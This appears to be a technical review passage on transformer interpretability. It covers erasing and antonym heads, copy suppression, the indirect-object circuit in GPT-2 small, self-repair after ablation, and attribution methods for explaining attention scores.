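Head 0.2 contributes +2 to the prediction of "bottom" and six other heads contribute −1.8 between them. The total of +0.2 is correct, but the separate figures can make it look as if the six heads oppose "bottom", when they are only removing what head 0.2 wrote. Ablating head 0.2 leaves the six with nothing to erase, so both contributions disappear and the prediction changes by only 0.2, not 2. A researcher could easily mistake this for self-repair, although no component has taken over the ablated head's work.

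Janiak and colleagues compared the contributions of head 0.2 and the six heads on 30 random samples of ordinary text. At every position, they measured each contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. For the six heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from reading head 0.2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70 and a fitted slope of −0.61, so for every logit that head 0.2 appears to add, the six heads remove 0.61 on average. This is less than the 91 percent of the whole vector that they remove, so some of the apparent contribution may be real, or later layers may remove more of it.

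They then built examples to make the method give misleading results. They chose four tokens whose unembedding vectors line up with head 0.2's output and wrote a prompt for each that makes the token a natural continuation. The model ranked the chosen token first every time.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Second | Model's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the | bottom | top | 1.07 |
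| I went to university at Michigan | State | University | 1.89 |
| The start of a Python class, ending in "def" | __ | get | 3.02 |
| The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist | Church | church | 0.94 |

According to direct logit attribution, head 0.2 contributes substantially to the lead of the top prediction in all four cases. Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts of the same length, and the attributed contribution hardly changed. Since the contribution is about the same without the sentence about the cupboard, the head cannot be using that sentence to work out that "bottom" should come next. When they repeated the test on four other heads, the ones with the largest attributed contribution to each prompt, the contributions changed a great deal.

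The replacement test alone does not show that head 0.2 has no effect on the prediction. A head that raised "bottom" by the same amount after every text would also pass, even though it would affect the prediction. The conclusion that most of the head's contribution never reaches the output also depends on the erasure results. Janiak and colleagues chose the tokens to make the method fail, so the examples don't show how often it fails in normal use.

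They advise testing a head on varied prompts with different correct answers. A head that always favors "bottom" will favor the wrong answer about as often as the right one, so its apparent contribution averages out. They also recommend combining direct logit attribution with interventions, which capture a head's indirect effects.

### Negative eigenvalues do not always mean deletion

GELU-4L's erasing heads were found through their outputs, while the 2021 conjecture started from the weights. Searching OV matrices for negative eigenvalues can find deleting heads, but it also finds antonym heads, which map a word to its opposite.

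When head 9.1 of Pythia-1b attends to a word from a list of 108 common words, its OV circuit raises that word's opposite more than any other word on the list a little over 60 percent of the time. The largest eigenvalues of its OV matrix are negative, with almost no imaginary part. Eleven of 13 models with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters seem to contain heads that raise opposites in this way, and these heads almost always have the same pattern of eigenvalues.

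A small example shows why. Let the vector for "hot" be c + d and the vector for "cold" be c − d, where c stands for temperature and d for the difference between the two words. Both c and d have length one, and they are at right angles. For simplicity, the unembedding uses the same vectors. The table compares three OV matrices for a head that attends to "hot" with a weight of 1. The last column shows what remains if the head is at the position of "hot" itself.

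| W_OV | Non-zero eigenvalues | Added to "hot" | Added to "cold" | Stream at "hot" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c cᵀ − d dᵀ | 1, −1 | 0 | +2 | 2c |
| −d dᵀ | −1 | −1 | +1 | c |
| −c cᵀ − d dᵀ | −1, −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The first matrix turns "hot" into "cold", and the third deletes "hot". Both have the eigenvalue −1 for d, and both give "cold" a lead of 2 over "hot". The second is in between. Head 15.3 of Pythia-2.8b looks something like the second matrix, since it lowers the logit of the word it attends to and raises the logit of its opposite.

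A head's effect depends as much on where it attends as on its matrix. If a head with the first matrix attends from the position of "hot" to that same position, it removes d and therefore the difference between "hot" and "cold". If the same head attends to "hot" from a later position whose stream contains neither word, it writes "cold". A head with the third matrix has nothing to delete at that later position, so it writes the negative of "hot" into the stream.

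One can separate the two kinds of head by looking at more than eigenvalues:

- The entries of the OV circuit show which logits the head changes. An antonym head's largest positive entry for a word is at the word's opposite, whereas a head that reverses its input has a strongly negative entry for the word itself. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found the second pattern in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. For 85 percent of tokens, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to that token. (The head uses this to lower the logits of tokens that earlier layers predict, which is a different job from clearing space.)
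- Attention patterns on real text show whether the head reads from its own position, or from another that contains the same component.
- The projection ratio shows whether the component was in the stream at the destination beforehand, and whether the head made it smaller.
- Interventions show what depends on the head. Blocking V-composition stops an eraser from erasing. Ablating an antonym head should make the model worse at predicting opposites, and in two of the four models tested, ablating the strongest antonym head did more damage to this task than ablating any other head.

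Negative eigenvalues don't even guarantee that a head writes the opposite of what it reads. For example, reversing every sign in the previous section's table for X and Y gives a matrix with eigenvalues −1 and −2, but attending to X raises the logit of X by 1.

Counting negative eigenvalues can be even worse. One analysis of a GPT-2 head suggested that the head is "self-suppressing" because 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues of the symmetric part of W_QK (the average of the matrix and its transpose) are negative. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, then examined all 9,512 heads in 14 models and found that exactly half of the non-zero eigenvalues of this symmetric part are negative in every head. O'Desky also proved that this follows from the matrix being a product of two thin factors, so it has nothing to do with what the head has learned. The same algebra applies to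 the symmetric part of W_OV, which is also a product of two thin factors, but not to the eigenvalues of W_OV itself, which Elhage and colleagues used.

Composition scores, such as those in Wang's map, cannot identify erasers either, because the scores stay the same when the sign of W_OV is reversed. A high V-composition score can therefore mean that the later head passes on or deletes what the earlier head wrote.

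### Evidence from larger models

There is little evidence that individual heads delete information in larger models. Nobody appears to have repeated the GELU-4L experiments on a larger model, and recent work covers whole layers or MLP neurons rather than individual heads.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and the stream itself. They interpret a negative value as erasing, a positive one as strengthening what is already there, and zero as adding something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school maths problems, the similarity is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and then largely negative until about the middle of the model, where it turns positive. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the same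 measure to other models and uses the point where the similarity changes sign as one estimate of how much of its depth a model uses.

The cosine similarity between the residual stream and what a layer writes to it is a crude guide to deletion. If the stream is (4, 10) and a layer writes (−4, 1.6), the similarity is zero, although the layer has completely removed the first component. A layer that shrinks the whole stream slightly gets a similarity of −1 without removing any particular piece of information. Csordás and colleagues also warn that features overlap in the stream, and that the measure misses new features when a layer writes them while erasing or strengthening others.

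In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) tested the other half of the 2021 conjecture, which concerns neurons, on the weights of 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They call a neuron a depletion neuron if it writes roughly the opposite of a direction it detects. These neurons occur mostly in the last few layers. One in OLMo-7B writes against "again" and is often active just before "meanwhile" or "instead", perhaps to prevent the model from predicting the similar word "again". But when "again" is already a weak candidate, the same neuron can strengthen it, so even here the weights alone do not determine the effect. They left ablations for later work.

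The two studies measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though one places most of the erasing in the first half of the model and the other at the very end. Csordás and colleagues compared the actual outputs of whole layers with the stream, while Gerstner and Schütze compared the weights of single neurons, regardless of which neurons are active on a given text.

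The clearest cancellation in larger models involves massive activations, which are extremely large values that a few tokens have in a few dimensions of the stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through seven Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early layers write these values, which persist through most of the model. Near the end, one or a few layers write values of about the same size and opposite sign, and the stream returns to normal. The layers in between use the large values to create attention sinks, which is the middle step of erasure that is missing for GELU-4L.

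MLP layers do most of the cancelling. Sun and colleagues list 13 attention or MLP layers that cancel massive activations, and only four of them are attention layers. In Qwen3 14B, however, the only layer listed is the model's last attention layer. The list covers whole layers, so it does not show how many of that layer's heads take part.

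## How does a model avoid copying the wrong word?

A copying head raises the logit of whatever word it attends to, even if that word is wrong. A model can avoid copying the wrong word if an earlier head changes the copying head's query to make it attend elsewhere, or if another head lowers the wrong word's logit. The copying head can't lower the logit itself because attention weights can't be negative. GPT-2 small contains heads that do each of these.

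### Mary or John

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification, and it can be solved by choosing the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the right name's average lead was 3.56 logits.

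They found 26 heads that do most of the work:

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
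| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | final "to" | varies |

The duplicate-token and induction heads mark the second "John" as a repeat and record where the first one is. The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) move this information to the final position, where it enters the queries of the name movers, which are copying heads. The name movers then attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Induction heads usually copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence, which here would be "went", but in this case later heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John".

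To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they replaced one head's output with its value from the second run, only along a chosen path, such as the one into the queries of the name movers. A path matters if this replacement shrinks the right name's lead.

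### Changing the query

The name movers' matrices are the same for every sentence, so the S-inhibition heads can affect them only through the residual stream. Let s be what the S-inhibition heads write at the final position and r the rest of the stream there. Ignoring layer normalisation, a name mover's score for source j is

(r + s)ᵀ W_QK x_j = rᵀ W_QK x_j + sᵀ W_QK x_j

Suppose "Mary" and "John" get the same score from the first term, and only these two positions matter. Each then gets half of the attention, and a copying head raises both logits equally. If the second term is 0 for "Mary" and −3 for "John", the attention weights become 0.95 for "Mary" and 0.05 for "John". A head that adds 4 to a word's logit at full attention now raises the logit for "Mary" by 3.6 more than the logit for "John".

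Two sets of measurements by Wang and colleagues support this account. When they patched the path from the S-inhibition heads into the name movers' queries, attention moved from "Mary" to the first "John". They also checked that the name movers copy names in general. When one of these heads attends fully to a name, more than 95 percent of the time that name is among the five tokens whose scores the head raises most, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

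The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by taking the heads' outputs from sentences in which they had swapped the names, their positions or both. The table shows the right name's average lead over the wrong name, in logits.

| Signal about the name | Position signal intact | Position signal reversed |
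|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, the model gives "John" almost as large a lead as it normally gives "Mary". The formula 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal fits all six numbers fairly well. Each signal is 1 if intact and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it comes from unrelated names. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this formula as its causal model of the task. Adding words before the sentence left the lead unchanged, so the position signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

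If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

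When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit but left the MLP layers intact, the model kept 87 percent of the lead. But the circuit is incomplete. They found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 logits. They also don't know what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend.

### Two heads that lower the right answer

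Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. They are negative heads, which mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. Heads that work against the right answer are odd in a trained model, and Wang and colleagues guessed that they make the model less likely to be confidently wrong.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues looked at what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. The prefix "All's fair in love and" illustrates their account:

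1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that already occurs in the text. The stream at "and" therefore contains a component along the unembedding vector of "love".
2. Head 10.7's QK matrix turns this component into a query that matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. Its OV circuit is negative, so it lowers the logit of "love". This leaves more probability for "war".

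The head does the same thing in the sentence about Mary and John. Name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the text, so head 10.7 attends to it and lowers its logit. "Mary" is correct, but the head can't distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. The reduction is too small to change the answer.

Both routes therefore rely on Q-composition. The S-inhibition heads reduce a copying head's attention to the unwanted word, while an early prediction increases a negative head's attention to the word that head will suppress.

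### Testing head 10.7 from its weights

The negative OV circuit is easy to see in the weights. McDougall and colleagues also report a looser test than the one in the previous section. For 99 percent of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the 5 percent it suppresses most. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a source token more than 10 percent of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78 percent of cases.

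To test the QK circuit, they asked whether a prediction of a token makes the head attend to that token. They computed

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

Each row of the matrix stands for a token the model is predicting, each column for a possible source token, and each entry is an attention score. MLP₀(W_E), the first MLP layer's output for each token, represents a source token in GPT-2 small better than the raw embedding does. In 95.7 percent of rows, the largest entry was on the diagonal, where the predicted token and the source token are the same.

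GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this result could also arise if the head simply attends to earlier copies of the current token, as a duplicate-token head does. To test this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with queries built from the current token instead of a predicted one, and compared head 10.7 with duplicate-token head 3.0. The table shows the median rank of the matching token among all possible sources, in a version of the calculation that includes the biases.

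| Query built from | Head 10.7 | Head 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted token | 1 | about 1,900 |
| Current token | 64 to 79 | 2 |

Head 10.7 responds mainly to what the model is about to predict, and head 3.0 responds to the token that is already there.

### How much of the head does copy suppression explain?

McDougall and colleagues next removed everything from head 10.7 except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5 percent of source tokens that the model predicted as most likely to come next, and replaced its output from the others with averages. They then projected the output from each remaining token onto that token's unembedding vector and kept the projection only if it lowered the token's logit.

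They measured the result with KL divergence, or how far one probability distribution is from another. If ablating the head's direct effect on the logits changes the model's predictions by 0.100 on average, and the reduced head leaves a difference of 0.0231, then the reduced head explains 1 − 0.0231/0.100 = 76.9 percent of the effect. They found this share on OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's training data. Restricting only the sources gave 95.2 percent and restricting only the output gave 81.1 percent, so most of the unexplained part is in what the head writes.

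Some of that part is probably suppression of related words. For example, when the head attends to "prisons", it can lower the score of "prison" more than that of "prisons" itself. In 42 percent of the cases examined, the token the head attended to (the source token) was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90 percent of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as a plural or a capitalised version. Projecting onto the source token's own vector discards much of this effect.

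The test behind the 76.9 percent figure is also less demanding than it sounds, because the reduced head keeps its original attention weights for the sources that pass the filter. The test therefore doesn't explain how strongly the head attends to them. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the component of the stream along each source token's unembedding vector, they recovered 25 percent of the effect. Including related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised this to 61 percent. Something else in the query therefore matters, but they don't know what. In 39 of the 57 worst failures, the original head attended most to a capitalised word.

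The result also depends on the metric. The reduced head accounts for 82 percent of the average change in loss but only 45 percent of the average absolute change. The same procedure recovers more than half of the KL divergence for many other heads, though head 10.7 has the highest share. There is strong evidence that copy suppression is the head's main function, but the 76.9 percent figure does not precisely measure how well researchers understand the head.

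It is also unclear why such heads develop. Head 10.7 makes the model's predictions less confident, which could lower its loss when it is wrong, but this may be a side effect of suppressing naive copying. The head worsens individual predictions almost as often as it improves them. Another theory is that negative heads counteract the tendency of shared embedding and unembedding matrices to predict the current token again. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models have separate matrices and also have copy suppression heads, though weaker ones.

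### Suppression in other models and tasks

In some models, negative heads help with the names task directly. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identified the most helpful suppressing head in each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. From the final position, these heads attend to the second occurrence of the repeated name, with average weights of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53, and lower that name's logit. Suppression develops later in training than copying. Before it appears, the models do worse than chance for a time because they output the repeated name.

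Head 10.7 also helps GPT-2 small recall a fact instead of copying a false statement from the text. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 account for 70 percent of the opposition to copying the false word. They lower the false word's logit rather than raise the true word's.

Larger models seem to spread suppression over more heads. *Copy Suppression* reports much weaker copy suppression heads in Llama-2 7B and 13B, and the heads in these models do not divide into positive and negative ones on the names task. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several answers, where a model must avoid repeating those it has already given. Attention suppresses the earlier answers, but most heads promote some tokens and suppress others.

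A similar problem arises when negation in a prompt rules out the usual answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) selected five heads in Gemma 3 12B and restored their outputs to what they would have been without the negation. This shifted the normalised gap between the original answer and an alternative by 21.4 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for random sets of heads. The difference was smaller in the 4B model, where the shifts were 29.5 and 12.0 percent.

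Suppression also doesn't have to come after copying. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which a negative head attends to the same tokens as a copying head in the same layer, so it can't be correcting the copying head's output. It seems to make small adjustments to the heads' combined output.

### Why ablating the copying heads changes so little

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the right name's lead fell by only 5 percent. This was the first known case of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

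self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Copy suppression produces self-repair automatically. Suppose the name movers add 3 logits to "Mary" and the negative heads take away 1. Without the name movers, the negative heads have little left to suppress, so "Mary" loses 3 logits but regains 1. After ablating the name movers, McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in every later component's contribution to the lead. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39 percent of the total. When they replaced only what these two heads receive from the name movers, both heads attended about equally to the two names. The 39 percent applies to one task and one set of ablated heads.

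Much of the rest comes from the backup name movers, which contribute little in the normal model but copy "Mary" once the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues found the difference between backup and negative heads in the weights. They combined a name mover's OV matrix with a later head's QK matrix and ranked 141 names by how strongly the later head would attend to each after the name mover had copied one of them. The copied name had a median rank of 1 for both negative heads, and between 136 and 141 for backup heads 10.2, 10.10 and 11.2. A name mover's output therefore steers these backup heads away from the copied name, and removing that output lets them attend to the name and copy it themselves.

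Backup heads are hard to find because ablating one in the intact model does little. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ranks heads by how much more damage ablating them does after the name movers are removed. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing three other heads instead of the name movers did similar damage but didn't reveal the backups. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

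Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Dropout can't be necessary, because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia models, which were trained without it. They ablated single heads on ordinary text in models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that self-repair is common in later layers but incomplete and very uneven. When the same head is ablated, later components may replace none of its effect on one token and more than all of it on the next.

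Rushing and Nanda also found that the final layer normalisation partly compensates for an ablated head, without involving any other head. It divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. Ablating a head whose output agrees with the rest of the stream reduces that standard deviation, so the division enlarges everything that remains. A 2 percent increase raises a logit of 15 by 0.3. They estimate, very roughly, that this makes up for 30 percent of an ablated head's direct effect. Some MLP neurons also compensate, because they normally cancel part of the head's output and stop doing so when the head is ablated. The neurons that do this vary between prompts.

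*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from the context, one after another from Pythia-410M. Copy suppression fell almost to zero, while the backup heads contributed more. When the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads, copy suppression weakened but the backup heads did not contribute more. Backup heads in this model therefore seem to depend on some less direct effect of removing the retrieval heads.

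Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition that was already there. Instead of removing a signal completely, they varied its strength λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured how much a later component contributes to the answer:

E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is the slope of its response to the signal. With own = 0.5 and γ = −1, a component lowers the right answer's score by 0.5 in the normal model and raises it by 0.5 when the signal is gone. On a true-or-false task in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On the names task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the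 formula, all with negative slopes.

The straight line is good evidence that these components respond gradually rather than switching on at some threshold. It is weaker evidence that they all oppose the answer before the ablation. For example, a component with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing in the normal model and 1 when the signal is removed, as a dormant backup head does. Ahmad and colleagues have found a common form for negative and backup heads, but the two still behave differently before an ablation.

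### The same task with two heads

GPT-2 small's circuit is much larger than the task requires. Adhikari's tiny models, described in the first section, solve a symbolic version of the task with two heads in one layer. Each sequence has three name positions followed by a marker, where the model makes its prediction. With six names, there are 60 possible sequences.

The model with one head could only guess between the two names, because it attended about equally to all positions and copied the names it found. Adhikari concludes that one head cannot both detect the right name and copy it. Simple arithmetic explains why, at least for a head that treats all names alike. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be its attention to the three name positions. To predict "Mary" after "Mary John John", a copying head needs p₁ > p₂ + p₃. To predict "John" after "Mary John Mary", it needs p₂ > p₁ + p₃. Adding the two conditions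 gives 0 > 2p₃, which is impossible.

A negative head with equal attention to all three positions does better at first. It lowers the repeated name twice as much as the other, so it ranks the two names correctly. But it also pushes both below the four names that are not in the sequence. Combining it with a head that copies the first two names solves the problem, for example with these contributions to the logits:

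| Name | Copying head | Negative head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs once | +3 | −1 | 2 |
| Occurs twice | +3 | −2 | 1 |
| Does not occur | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained model's first head works much like the copying head in the table. It attends to the first two positions regardless of which names are there, and copies both names. The second head is more complicated. It attends to the third position and, on average, to whichever of the first two names is not repeated.

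This attention pattern is surprising in a one-layer model because the scores of the first two names cannot depend on the third. For any pair of names, the ratio between their attention weights is the same whichever one recurs. The average can still shift if the head gives some names higher scores than others, since attention to a high-scoring name is split between two positions when that name occurs twice. The second head must therefore score some names differently from others. The argument against a single head doesn't strictly rule out a solution that uses such differences, although training did not find one.

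The task is much easier than in real sentences because the fixed format always puts the repeated name in the third position. Without position vectors, the two-head model's accuracy fell to about 70 percent. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by nearly 100 percent, while removing it from the values or keys reduced accuracy by 93 and 27 percent, respectively. Like GPT-2 small, this two-layer model depends heavily on changing the query.

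## How can one explain why a head attended where it did?

Wang and colleagues learned why the name movers attend to "Mary" by patching one path after another in sentences built for the purpose. Researchers at Anthropic have a more general method, the attribution graph, which traces how a model completes a single prompt, but its original form did not explain why heads attend where they do.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, predicts "Sally" after the words "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The nodes of an attribution graph are features, which are directions in activation space that respond to a describable property, such as the name Sally. The edges show how much one feature contributes to another or to a logit. The calculation holds the attention patterns fixed so that these contributions add up. The graph for this prompt has a strong edge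 from "Sally" features at the word "Sally" to the logit of "Sally", so the model evidently copied the name. But because the calculation takes the attention weights as given, the graph can't explain why heads attended to "Sally" and not to "visiting" or "sad".

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting attention scores into contributions from features. They first train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. This is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Write u_a for the direction of feature a, and f_a(i) for how strongly the feature is active at position i. The stream is then

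x_i = Σ_a f_a(i) u_a + c + e_i

where c is a constant vector and e_i is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Substituting this into the attention score gives

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (u_aᵀ W_QK u_b) + terms that contain c or e

For each pair of features, the expression in brackets is a single number fixed during training. The text determines only which features are active and how strongly. The terms add up to the exact score, and the researchers list them by size.

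A variant of the Sally prompt shows how to read such a list. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The table uses invented numbers to split the score from the second "Mary" to "Sue" by pairs of query and key features. Each entry is the product of the query feature's strength, the key feature's strength and the fixed number for the pair.

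| | Key: token after "Mary" (strength 1) | Key: name of an aunt or uncle (strength 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" (strength 2) | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Query: name of an aunt or uncle (strength 1) | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

The score is 5.4, of which 3 comes from an exact match on "Mary" and 2 from a looser match on aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues found both of these pairs in Haiku, and no strong contributions from the two cross pairs. A head with only one dimension could not produce this pattern. Its score would be one number from the query times one number from the key, so the products along the two diagonals of the table would be equal, but here they are 6 and 0. Real scores also contain other kinds of pairs. For example, the constant part of the query interacts with features for names in general, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the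 destination token is.

To use the method, one also has to know which heads to explain. For an edge from feature s at position j to feature t at position i in the next layer, head h contributes

f_s(j) f_t(i) A^h_ij (u_tᵀ W_OV^h u_s)

Kamath and colleagues call this the head's loading on the edge. The formula works only between neighbouring layers. When features are further apart, their connection can run through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Over three layers of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or none in each layer, giving 13³ = 2,197 combinations. The researchers therefore need features at every layer. A drawback is that edges then also run through MLP layers, where the calculated contributions may hold only for inputs close to the one under study.

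### Aunts, opposites and correct answers

In the Sally prompt, a small set of heads carries the name to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores come mainly from two kinds of pairs, one that favours any name and one that favours names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this on the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. They scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to these heads' QK circuits. The model then stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They left the heads' values unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it.

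The researchers suspect that they had to change so many heads because of self-repair, in which a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

Another set of heads, in earlier layers, marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. These heads attend from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt", and their scores come mostly from "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key. This makes them more like head 4.11 of GPT-2, which also relies on names, than like the purely positional heads that Fittschen and colleagues analyzed. But the analysis leaves out position, which probably matters here too, because in a text with several titles and names, each name has to attend to the title next to it.

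The second case is antonym heads, whose fixed OV circuits turn a word into its opposite. These heads would do harm if they were active in every sentence, so something has to switch them on. Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The attention scores of the heads that turn "small" into "large" depend on "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the query, "grand" became much less likely and the model began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features in the key had a similar but weaker effect. The OV matrix can therefore store the mapping from "small" to "large" permanently, and the query determines whether the model uses it.

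In the third case, the model must choose the year the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original graph showed only that "B" features at the letter B raised the logit of "B". The new analysis found heads that attend to tokens with an active "correct answer" feature. Part of the score comes from the constant part of the query, so these heads always lean towards correct answers, and they do so more strongly when the query contains a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature at option B and injected it at A or C, and the effects on the model's answer supported their account. They could not work out how the model computes the "correct answer" feature, because much of the input from other positions was in the error terms e.

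Asked yes-or-no questions about a banana's colour, Haiku confirms that it is yellow and denies that it is red. Tracing back from either answer leads to much the same features at the word "banana". The answers differ because different heads carry these features. Concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and discordance heads do so if they don't. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the concordance heads' attention scores and lowers those of the discordance heads, and "red" has the reverse effect. In the prompt about a yellow banana, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries only. The attention of both sets changed as expected, and the answer flipped to "No".

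The same heads also seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", the matching pair consists of a feature for numbers at intervals of five, active at "23", and a feature for the number 5. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first computes the sum and then compares it with the stated answer. The eigenvalues of W_QK lean positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, which one can check without any features. (O'Desky's proof that exactly half are negative concerns only the symmetric part of W_QK, so it doesn't explain this away.)

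The interventions make these cases more convincing than a list of feature pairs alone would. But each case covers only one or a few prompts, and a head's role in one prompt may be a small part of what it does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at the multiple-choice head on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples where it was most active. They now think the head has a more general role, retrieving content that the model has marked as relevant when the model is about to produce something that matches.

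### Competition, position and sheer numbers

A position's attention weight depends on the scores of the other positions as well as its own, so explaining its score does not fully explain its weight. Suppose the text about Aunt Mary Sue also mentions an Aunt Sally. At "Sally", the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature is as strong as at "Sue", but the "token after 'Mary'" feature is absent. The score for "Sally" is then 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, compared with 5.4 for "Sue", and softmax gives "Sue" about 20 times as much attention. The difference of 3 comes entirely from the exact match. The looser match looks important in a list of contributions for "Sue" alone, but it adds 2 to both scores and so has no effect on how much more attention "Sue" gets than "Sally".

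Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but they have to find the important competing keys by hand. Nine months later, Luger and colleagues were still studying one pair of positions at a time, and noted that they would miss any logic based on competition between keys. The basic formula also has no term for the distance between tokens. It gives each pair of features a fixed number, but with rotary encoding that number changes with the distance between the two tokens.

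The number of terms is a practical difficulty. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, the score between them has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes attention with simple rules. It assumes that one feature at each position is enough, and lists this assumption as a weakness. It also warns that the features that matter for what a head writes may differ from those that matter for where it attends.

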